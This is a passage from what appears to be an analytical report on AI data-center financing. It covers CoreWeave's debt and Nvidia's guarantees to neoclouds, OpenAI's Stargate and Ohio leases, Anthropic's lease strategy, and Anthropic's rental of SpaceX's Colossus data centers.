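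In this example, rents could fall by 33% in year four before the parent had to add money, because the subsidiary needs $268 million to cover its costs and the loan payment. CoreWeave would want a five-year loan because repaying $700 million in three equal instalments would cost about $303 million in the first year, including interest, and the subsidiary has only $300 million after running costs.

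CoreWeave defends short contracts by arguing that they pay much better. It charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts, compared with $20–25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The higher rates could let it recover its costs before the chips age. But if rates fall, a company with short contracts loses revenue sooner, and CoreWeave's building leases run for 12 to 15 years.

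### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has a strong interest in keeping these companies solvent, since they buy a great many of its chips. By its July 2026 quarter it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support data centers, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI clouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of four items in the quarterly accounts of Nvidia:

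| Commitment | Maximum | What Nvidia has promised |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud agreements | $36.0 billion | To rent capacity from cloud companies that buy its systems |
| Leases for third parties | $20.0 billion | To lease data centers for about 15 years; it expects to pass the leases on |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | $3.5 billion | To cover lease payments if the cloud company defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site | $105.0 billion | To cover part of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults |

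The headline about neoclouds is somewhat misleading, because OpenAI's Ohio site accounts for 64% of the total and OpenAI is a lab. Nvidia signed those guarantees in August, after the quarter ended but before it published its accounts. The other three items add up to $59.5 billion. Nvidia hasn't named the companies that will take over the $20 billion of leases, but the research firm SemiAnalysis expects them to be neoclouds, according to 卜 in *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元！SemiAnalysis：未来可能突破1万亿美元*.

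The AI cloud agreements guarantee a neocloud a minimum income. Suppose Nvidia promises to rent $1 billion of capacity from a new company. If that company finds other customers for $800 million of it, Nvidia's obligation drops to $200 million, and Nvidia may also get a share of what those customers pay. If it finds no other customers, Nvidia has to rent the whole $1 billion. Lenders can then finance the chips without relying on the neocloud's sales forecasts, and Nvidia can sell it the chips.

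Under the lease guarantees, Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults, and the amount it could owe shrinks as the tenant pays its rent. The Ohio guarantees take effect in nine phases as the site is completed, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. They end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia could comfortably afford the AI cloud agreements even if nobody else wanted the capacity. They would cost it at most $8 billion in any fiscal year up to 2031, about an eighth of its operating profit in the July quarter alone. It had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The risk is that many customers fail at once, when Nvidia's chip sales would also be falling.

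### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

Investors had been growing more confident in CoreWeave as recently as June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that Applied Digital, one of CoreWeave's landlords, borrowed $1.59 billion that month to build a data center for it. The interest rate was 7%, down from 10% in November 2025. CoreWeave itself sold bonds yielding 9.675%.

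By mid-October those bonds yielded about 15%, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and Reuters said CoreWeave's bonds had reached "distressed levels", a term investors often use for bonds that yield at least ten percentage points more than government debt. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15% on 14 October, after the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of the yield. The bonds fell again the following week, as a Korean neocloud's stock market listing went badly (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*).

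Firmus had withdrawn its share sale earlier that month. *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. John Pearce, chief investment officer of a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had a compelling story but not a compelling valuation. Nvidia then began talks about investing hundreds of millions of dollars more in the company. Lambda and Nscale also held back from listing.

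Huang said that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts" and that CoreWeave wouldn't need another Nvidia guarantee. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, privately blamed younger companies such as Firmus for damaging the sector's reputation, according to Parekh. His co-founder Brannin McBee told the Financial Times that he wanted to borrow from insurers, whose access to capital he called "unlimited".

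Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns CoreWeave shares, gave Edwards a more substantial defence. CoreWeave had $103.7 billion of signed contracts at the end of June, mostly take-or-pay commitments from customers that he considered very likely to pay. But these commitments depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. OpenAI's agreement, for example, lets it end an order and recover unused prepayments if an event outside CoreWeave's control delays the order for 30 days. In the third quarter, CoreWeave reclassified $1.9 billion of prepayments "as contracts became cancellable", according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave hasn't disclosed any cancellations.

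On 10 November, Intrator said that CoreWeave would stop selling unsecured debt at current yields and didn't need to sell any. This is a big change for a company that had raised $14.5 billion from unsecured notes in the previous nine months. CoreWeave now plans to rely mostly on chip-backed loans, supplier credit, its own cash flow and customers' prepayments. It expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments added only $3.5 billion to its operating cash in the first nine months of the year, although that figure may be net of services it had already delivered. CoreWeave also has to repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027.

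Nvidia became more cautious about the sector. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive since Huang's resignation in November, promised to examine companies and their business plans very closely before supporting them (박, 2026, *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것"*). Nvidia's AI cloud agreements fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the October quarter, while the ceiling on its guarantees rose to $118 billion. Nvidia also stressed that a neocloud must finance its equipment and get its data center running before such a commitment takes effect. The commitment can therefore help a neocloud borrow, but it doesn't provide emergency cash to one that has already run out of money.

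By 25 November, CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielding 17.9%. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring the company's debt had reached a record 13.14% of the insured amount a year. The 68% in the title depends on how much lenders would recover, and the price of insurance also includes a reward for taking the risk, so the figure is not a forecast of bankruptcy.

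Nine days later, news came that CoreWeave had completed a $4.35 billion chip-backed loan for its contract with Meta. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of it, and its interest rate is only three percentage points above the benchmark, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts orders at more than $8 billion, but either figure shows strong demand. Early pricing suggested a yield of 7–7.5%, less than half that on CoreWeave's own notes. Investors were still willing to lend against Meta's contract and the chips, but not against CoreWeave's general promise to repay. This gives Meta a lot of influence over what CoreWeave can afford to build.

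### Wider access, or more customers for Nvidia?

Nvidia says its agreements with AI clouds broaden access to computing for start-ups, businesses, researchers and governments. Neoclouds have given large labs a wider choice of supplier. OpenAI could rent from CoreWeave without going through Microsoft, and Anthropic has contracts with several neoclouds. The benefit to smaller developers is harder to see at CoreWeave, where three customers bring in almost three-quarters of the revenue. Other neoclouds may serve more small customers, but a neocloud that needs a large loan has good reason to prefer a customer like Meta.

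Neoclouds do much less to widen the choice of chips. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, points out that neoclouds don't build competing chips, while Nvidia's biggest customers do. Nvidia's financial backing can therefore help build a market that Google and Amazon don't control. A neocloud can buy AMD's chips too, but Nvidia's capacity agreements support purchases of Nvidia's systems.

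Tunguz thinks tighter financing will make Nvidia rely more on the hyperscalers again, though there is little evidence of this so far. The share of Nvidia's data center revenue from outside the hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the October quarter, but revenue from those customers still grew by about 18%.

Nvidia gains influence over neoclouds because it can decide which ones get the support they need to borrow, but it doesn't control whom they serve. Under the AI cloud agreements, a neocloud can take capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to someone else at a better price. This option matters most while demand is strong. In a slump, Nvidia could become the main customer for computing capacity nobody else wanted, and could use it for its own research.

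### Who would control the chips after a default?

Lenders have the strongest legal claim on chips that secure a loan. If CoreWeave seriously breaches a customer's contract, four of its newer loans let lenders stop any of the deal's cash from reaching the parent company. At least one, the $8.5 billion loan from March, also lets them do this if the parent goes bankrupt. Lenders could then try to enforce their claim on the chips, although a bankruptcy court might delay them.

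Lenders would often do poorly by taking the chips out and selling them. The chips need power, cooling, networking and people who know how to run them, and a sudden sale of tens of thousands of used GPUs would drive down the price. Lenders would usually do better to keep the machines running where they are, perhaps under a new operator, and collect the customer's rent. The customer therefore has considerable bargaining power even though it doesn't own the chips, because the lenders' security is worth much less without that rent.

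A customer that had paid in advance would be in a weaker position if it wanted to leave. CoreWeave spends much of that money on construction, so it might not have the cash for a refund. Even if OpenAI had paid every bill, it could also lose access to working machines while lenders and landlords fought over them in court.

Nvidia would have no automatic right to take back chips it had sold. Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia's risk was limited partly because its platform was "fungible" and could serve other business if a partner's plans changed, according to Fortune (2026). That flexibility protects Nvidia well on chips it hasn't delivered yet and capacity it has a contract to rent, but much less on installed chips that already secure someone else's loan. Nvidia would still matter as a possible tenant, a source of financing for a buyer and the software supplier.

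CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan terms, and it hasn't disclosed a cash trap. Nobody has yet tested these rights in a CoreWeave default, so a lab can't be sure how quickly a new operator would take over or whether its service would continue in the meantime.

### Screening customers and protecting model weights

CoreWeave can easily identify its largest customers, but a neocloud has more trouble checking a small company that rents a few hundred chips through a reseller, perhaps on behalf of someone else. A cloud company with idle machines and a loan payment due also has a reason not to check too closely. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed denied breaking the law. Hyperscalers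 have larger compliance teams and depend less on any one rental, so they can turn a customer away more easily.

CoreWeave is young, but SemiAnalysis ranked it above every hyperscaler in its 2025 ratings of GPU clouds, which cover security as well as speed and reliability. Many smaller providers were rated much lower. The ratings are weak evidence of whether CoreWeave could stop a government's hackers from stealing a lab's model weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have spent far longer defending against such attackers. Amazon also designs the Nitro hardware that separates customers from Amazon's staff, while CoreWeave uses Nvidia's network processors for much of that separation.

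A neocloud's financial trouble would also create a security problem, because if it defaulted, a new operator might take over servers that still held a lab's weights. Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a model usually has to be decrypted to run. A lab would therefore want a contractual right to erase the machines before anyone else took them over, and enough warning to do so. It could negotiate these terms much more easily before signing than after the neocloud had missed a loan payment.

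## OpenAI's Stargate: attempts by labs to control their own data centers

Neoclouds gave labs more companies to rent from, but labs that rent from them still depend on another company's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to take more control of their data centers. OpenAI's attempt, Stargate, began in January 2025 as a plan for a new company that would spend $500 billion on data centers. By late 2026, OpenAI had a 20-year lease on a planned campus in Ohio that would be among the largest in the world, but there was no public record of it owning a large data center.

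### The layers of a data center

A data center has four layers, and a lab can own or rent each separately. The first is the land and its power supply, including permits and a grid connection. The second is the building with its cooling and electrical equipment, which the industry calls a powered shell when it has power but no computers. The third is the chips, along with their servers and network. The fourth is operation, where often one company looks after the building and another runs the computers.

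| Site and user | Land and power | Building | Chips | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | Lancium's campus | Built by Crusoe | Oracle | Oracle, as a cloud service |
| Lake Mariner, New York (Anthropic) | TeraWulf | Project companies set up by TeraWulf | AI XPV Platform, a leasing company | Fluidstack |
| Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, planned) | Private and federal land; SB Energy is developing the site | SB Energy | All Nvidia; owner not announced | SB Energy runs the building |

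Abilene was the first Stargate site. According to AI Productivity, the developer Crusoe built it on a campus owned by the energy company Lancium. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that the site runs on Oracle's cloud. OpenAI calls Abilene its "first campus", but it uses Oracle's chips there, much as it uses Microsoft's on Azure.

Lake Mariner involves more companies. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), TeraWulf's project companies borrow money to build the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a data center operator, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Anthropic separately leases its TPUs from AI XPV Platform, one of the two leasing companies that Broadcom backs.

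Most of the cost of a data center is the computers. 22V Research (2026) puts the price of a powered shell at about $2 million per megawatt a year, while recent deals for complete Nvidia systems cost about $16 million on the same basis. A lab that has leased only a shell has therefore arranged about an eighth of the spending it needs.

### How Stargate changed

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as "a new company" that would invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, according to Fortune's *What is the Stargate AI project* (2025). SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. TipRanks' *OpenAI and SoftBank invest $38B in Stargate project* reports that those two companies each pledged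 $19 billion and would each own 40%. Their pledges covered less than 8% of the $500 billion, so the rest had to come from lenders and other investors.

By September 2025, "Stargate" had a much broader meaning. In a joint announcement with OpenAI and Oracle, SoftBank (2025) called it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The partners' total of nearly 7 gigawatts included five new sites, the Abilene site and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave. CoreWeave rents out its own chips, so the total did not show how much OpenAI or the joint venture would own.

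OpenAI tried to build its own data centers that year, but lenders wanted much higher interest than it was willing to pay, according to *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, a summary of a Tom's Hardware article from February 2026. It instead made a deal with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in which the two companies share the risk of cost overruns.

The partners also argued for months over who would control the sites, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* reports. They eventually reached a compromise for a 1-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank's energy and data center company, SB Energy, would build and own it, while OpenAI would design it and take a long lease. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which made OpenAI a part-owner of the company it would lease from.

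In March 2026, The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plans to build and own data centers and would rent from cloud companies instead. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company split its infrastructure staff into teams for design, partnerships and operations. OpenAI also gave up a planned expansion of the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.0 gigawatts. In April it paused its British Stargate project, citing regulation and energy costs (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

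The claim that OpenAI had abandoned the joint venture "in practice" comes from anonymous sources. But OpenAI told reporters that Stargate was an umbrella term for its compute strategy, and the large contracts it has signed since fit that description better than the original one.

### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's guarantee

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its lease in Pike County, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. The 10 gigawatts in many headlines refers to the power generation that SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build. It would support about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, roughly four times the power of all the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

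The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI will pay rent only on completed capacity, so SB Energy and its lenders bear much of the cost of delays. The project still needs permits, environmental reviews and financing.

Nvidia is both a supplier to the campus and one of its financial backers. SB Energy (2026) says that Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in the company and support the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia also has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. Because the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, OpenAI can't use AMD's chips or chips of its own design there, even if they turn out to be cheaper.

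Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of how Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion would work. If OpenAI gave up the lease and SB Energy couldn't find another tenant, SB Energy might have to sell the site, and Nvidia would pay any loss in value up to the limit. For example, if the guarantee valued a completed part of the site at $80 billion and a buyer paid only $50 billion, Nvidia would owe the other $30 billion.

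The rent is secret, but 22V Research's price gives an idea of how much protection this is. Twenty years' rent on the first 4.25 gigawatts would come to

4,250 megawatts × $2 million × 20 years = $170 billion,

so the guarantee would cover up to about 62% of it. Nvidia had considered going much further. In July it was discussing a $250 billion guarantee and a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*.

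Neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has announced who will own the chips. Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026) cites an earlier report that OpenAI would control the equipment, and the talks about financing a purchase also suggest this. But OpenAI could control the chips without owning them by leasing them from a special-purpose company, as Anthropic does with its TPUs.

### What OpenAI will own in Georgia

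The Georgia project, announced in July, comes closest to the original idea of Stargate. *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it is the first data center whose design and development OpenAI will lead. *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (w.media, 2026) describes four buildings on 1,400 acres and contrasts the project with leasing from another operator.

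OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says that the company is contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, which will arrive in stages between 2028 and 2032. But it says that "significant work remains" on financing and the operating model, and it doesn't name an owner for the land, the buildings or the chips. OpenAI expects to be the county's largest taxpayer, which would be consistent with owning the campus, although tenants often pay the property tax on buildings they lease. OpenAI could also develop the campus, sell it to an investor and rent it back.

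The reported cost of the Georgia campus suggests that OpenAI would own at most the buildings, not the chips. The county valued the project at $20 billion, while *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives the higher figure in its title. Even $30 billion is only about $9.4 million per megawatt. Developers of five sites for Anthropic borrowed $10.6 million per megawatt for buildings alone, and Anthropic's TPU systems cost roughly another $34 million per megawatt. Chips for the Georgia campus would probably cost far more than the campus, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it will pay for them.

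### Anthropic's $321 billion of leases

Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips and puts them in dedicated buildings, while its partners find the sites, secure the power and manage the facilities. The first such data center opened in 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) presents the strategy as a plan for the company's "own" data centers, which is misleading given these arrangements.

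*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) confirms two often-quoted figures from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028.

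Comparing the two numbers directly exaggerates the contrast, because one covers six months of spending and the other covers many years of rent. If the leases lasted ten years on average, they would cost about $32 billion a year, still more than 30 times the rate of Anthropic's spending on property and equipment.

The $321.4 billion probably includes a lot of chips as well as buildings. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in July to a 20-year, $19 billion lease of a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky from TeraWulf, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). That is about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, close to 22V Research's price for a powered shell. At the Kentucky price, $321.4 billion would lease nearly 7 gigawatts of buildings for 20 years.

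Anthropic also has a partnership with two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) says that its funds and GIC will own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers with Anthropic as the main tenant. The funds and GIC will provide most of the equity for each project.

### What a lease gives a lab

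Under American accounting rules, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a set period. An ordinary cloud contract provides computing capacity rather than specific machines. The cloud company chooses, maintains and replaces the machines, and can usually move a customer's work to different ones.

A lab that leases a whole building can decide what goes inside, unless the lease restricts it as in Ohio. It can also delay that decision. Anthropic says its strategy is to "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Suppose it leases a building that will open in 2028. It can wait until 2027 to see whether TPUs, Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs offer the best value, provided that the building can power and cool any of them. Five years later, the lab may install a new generation of chips without looking for another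 site.

The drawback is that the lab has to pay for the building even if the chips arrive late. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years and are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity. They also require it to cover the cost of fuel for gas-fired power plants, with no upper limit. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom last only five years, so one power contract could span four sets of chips. If AI developers needed much less electricity in 2040 than they expect, Anthropic might still be paying for a gas plant it no longer wanted.

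### Why labs want control

Cost is one reason labs try to control their own data centers. Renting 100 megawatts of complete Nvidia systems at 22V Research's price costs $1.6 billion a year, while renting a powered shell of the same size costs $200 million a year. Filling the shell with TPUs would cost about $3.5 billion, which a lab could repay over five years at 5.75% interest for about $810 million a year. The total is roughly $1.0 billion a year, leaving up to $600 million a year for staff, maintenance and any electricity not included in the rent. The saving from leasing a shell is smaller than this gap suggests, because a megawatt of TPUs may do less work than a megawatt of Nvidia's newest chips, and some of the gap is Nvidia's profit rather than the cloud company's.

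Designing the site can also make the chips more productive. A large training run may have to stop when a single component fails, so OpenAI and Nvidia are working together to design and test the Ohio campus so that runs go longer between interruptions. In Georgia, OpenAI plans to cut the data center's power use when households need the electricity, which could make a utility more willing to connect it.

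A dedicated building also gives a lab better security if the lease lets the lab decide who may enter and what happens to old disks. The lab no longer shares a building with a cloud company's other customers. It still has to trust the site's operator, which is another company at both Lake Mariner and the Ohio campus.

Anthropic also wants to depend less on its rivals Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Leasing from TeraWulf or Theseus helps, but a rival may still be involved. Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner, and if Fluidstack stopped paying, Google could take over the lease and would then control the building where a competitor's models ran. By June 2026 Anthropic was also discussing Google guarantees for leases on facilities it would operate itself, according to PWS's *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*.

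### Why labs keep renting

Credit was the main obstacle for OpenAI in 2025, but Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's experience that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. These findings are compatible because lenders didn't want to finance a young company's construction projects at a low interest rate, but were willing to lend to a company with a long lease, valuable collateral and a guarantee from Google or Broadcom.

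In Anthropic's TPU financing, investors accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but they wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the gap, because the borrower also has to repay the supported debt first. The guarantee therefore saves at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

Credit now matters less for Anthropic, which raised far more in its November share sales than it would need for a few large campuses. The company says in its prospectus that it expects more capital spending and more leases.

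Speed may matter more. Vaughan writes in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that every server Anthropic connects sooner could be extremely profitable. Like cloud companies, developers may already have sites with power and permits. Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers for their five sites, so work could go ahead at all five at once.

Renting also moves some of the construction risk to others. Sam Altman said of projects this large that "so much stuff goes wrong", according to AI Productivity. But a 20-year lease doesn't protect a lab if it overestimates demand. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030 fell from about $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and then rose to about $750 billion within a year. Promising to pay rent into the 2040s is a considerable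 risk for a company whose plans change this much.

Landlords and chip lessors can also fail. Cape Fear Advisors point to Anthropic's warning that partners who can't get outside financing might deliver capacity late, charge more or not deliver at all.

### From renting to owning?

The labs still rent most of their computing power. OpenAI planned to own data centers but then mostly signed leases and cloud contracts, though Georgia could become an exception. Anthropic has moved from renting computers towards renting buildings and chips separately. This gives it more control than a cloud customer has, but other companies still own nearly everything it uses.

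Who owns and runs a data center matters to a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, runs the cloud service and knows that OpenAI is the customer. A government that wanted to stop a training run there could order Oracle to shut off the machines, as well as ordering OpenAI to stop.

An order to the owner of the chips would make less sense at Lake Mariner, because the owner, AI XPV Platform, is a financing company and doesn't run them. TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings, but a landlord normally can't know which model a tenant is training. The landlord might be able to cut the power, but that would also stop Anthropic from serving its customers from that site. Fluidstack is closer to the machines, but only Anthropic knows what each job is for. A duty to report dangerous training runs would therefore work best if it applied to the lab.

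Rules that apply only to cloud providers might not cover some of these arrangements. If Anthropic leases a building from one company and chips from another, and runs the computers itself, there may be no cloud provider to vet Anthropic or report its activity. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the rules to any company that controls a large cluster of chips, whether or not it owns them.

In Ohio the federal government has an additional role because part of the campus is on Department of Energy land. Axios reports that this gives the Commerce Department control over the power supply, which will come from a new $33 billion gas plant that Japan has promised to fund. The government could therefore influence the site as a landlord and power supplier, without passing any law about AI. Its influence would depend on the land and power agreements, particularly on whether they let officials interrupt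 the supply for reasons unrelated to energy or safety.

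## SpaceX and Anthropic: renting a data center from a competitor

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. SpaceX has since become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, but from early 2027 either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

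### How SpaceX came to have chips to spare

Musk's AI company, xAI, built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok and later added a larger site, Colossus 2. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts spending on AI infrastructure at $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion.

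Grok didn't attract enough paying users to fill the machines. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Anthropic had more demand than its machines could handle. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing at an annual pace of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was also about to list its shares, and a big tenant would let it show investors income from those chips instead of a multibillion-dollar write-down.

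Colossus 1 also had technical problems. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays when it connected the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. These faults matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one calculation and keep exchanging results. If half of them finish a step in one second and the rest need two, the faster half spends half its time waiting, unless engineers give it more of the work. The faults matter less when running a finished model, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses the site to run finished models.

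Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out the site because it couldn't make it work for Grok, not because it had capacity to spare, but both were probably true. Musk says SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, and there weren't enough Grok users to keep Colossus 1 busy. Axios cites a report that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential. That fits either explanation, because the figure falls both when chips are waiting for data and when they have no work.

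### The terms

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the deal on 6 May but did not give a price. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. By June it also included part of Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs, and the companies kept expanding the deal.

| Disclosed in | Full monthly price | Possible total | Earliest notice |
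|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, May and June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion, through May 2029 | After three months |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, September 2026 | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |

The first row follows Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) and SpaceX's final prospectus. The September figure comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), which relays Reuters. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the October terms from Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same price, ceiling and exit from early 2027. The $3.1 billion applies once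 SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. In every version, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

Musk caused some confusion in May by calling the arrangement a 180-day lease, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The agreement described in the prospectus ran to 2029, but either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so it was certain to last only about 180 days. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

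SpaceX has other tenants. Google rents about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. According to Wccftech, the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, under a contract from July 2026 to June 2029.

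### What a notice period costs

Suppose SpaceX has delivered everything and one side gives notice on both agreements. Unless the contracts say otherwise, SpaceX has to keep the machines running for 90 days and Anthropic has to keep paying for them:

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 365 × 90 ≈ $9.2 billion.

At the June price, the same notice period would have cost about $3.7 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one agreement could end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. If both ended then, Anthropic would pay for between four months of the full capacity ($12.4 billion) and six months ($18.6 billion), counting from December. The total is uncertain because the companies haven't published how the monthly price divides between the two agreements. Either amount is only 10–15% of the $120.5 billion ceiling. SpaceX can't count on the rest, so a lender shouldn't treat it like revenue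 from a take-or-pay contract.

### Could SpaceX double or triple the rent?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November 2026 that SpaceX could use the clause to raise its price. If data center capacity became scarce, he said, SpaceX could give notice and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the rent, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that he expected newly elected Democratic governors to cancel tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction.

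The size of the bill is one reason for doubt:

| Rent | Per month | Per quarter | Share of Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As agreed | $3.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 55% |
| Doubled | $6.2 billion | $18.6 billion | 110% |
| Tripled | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion | 165% |

Anthropic's revenue will probably be much higher by the time SpaceX could charge this. If revenue keeps growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it will reach about $33 billion in the second quarter of 2027. Doubled rent would then equal 56% of revenue, and tripled rent 84%. Anthropic also has enough cash to pay the higher rent for a while.

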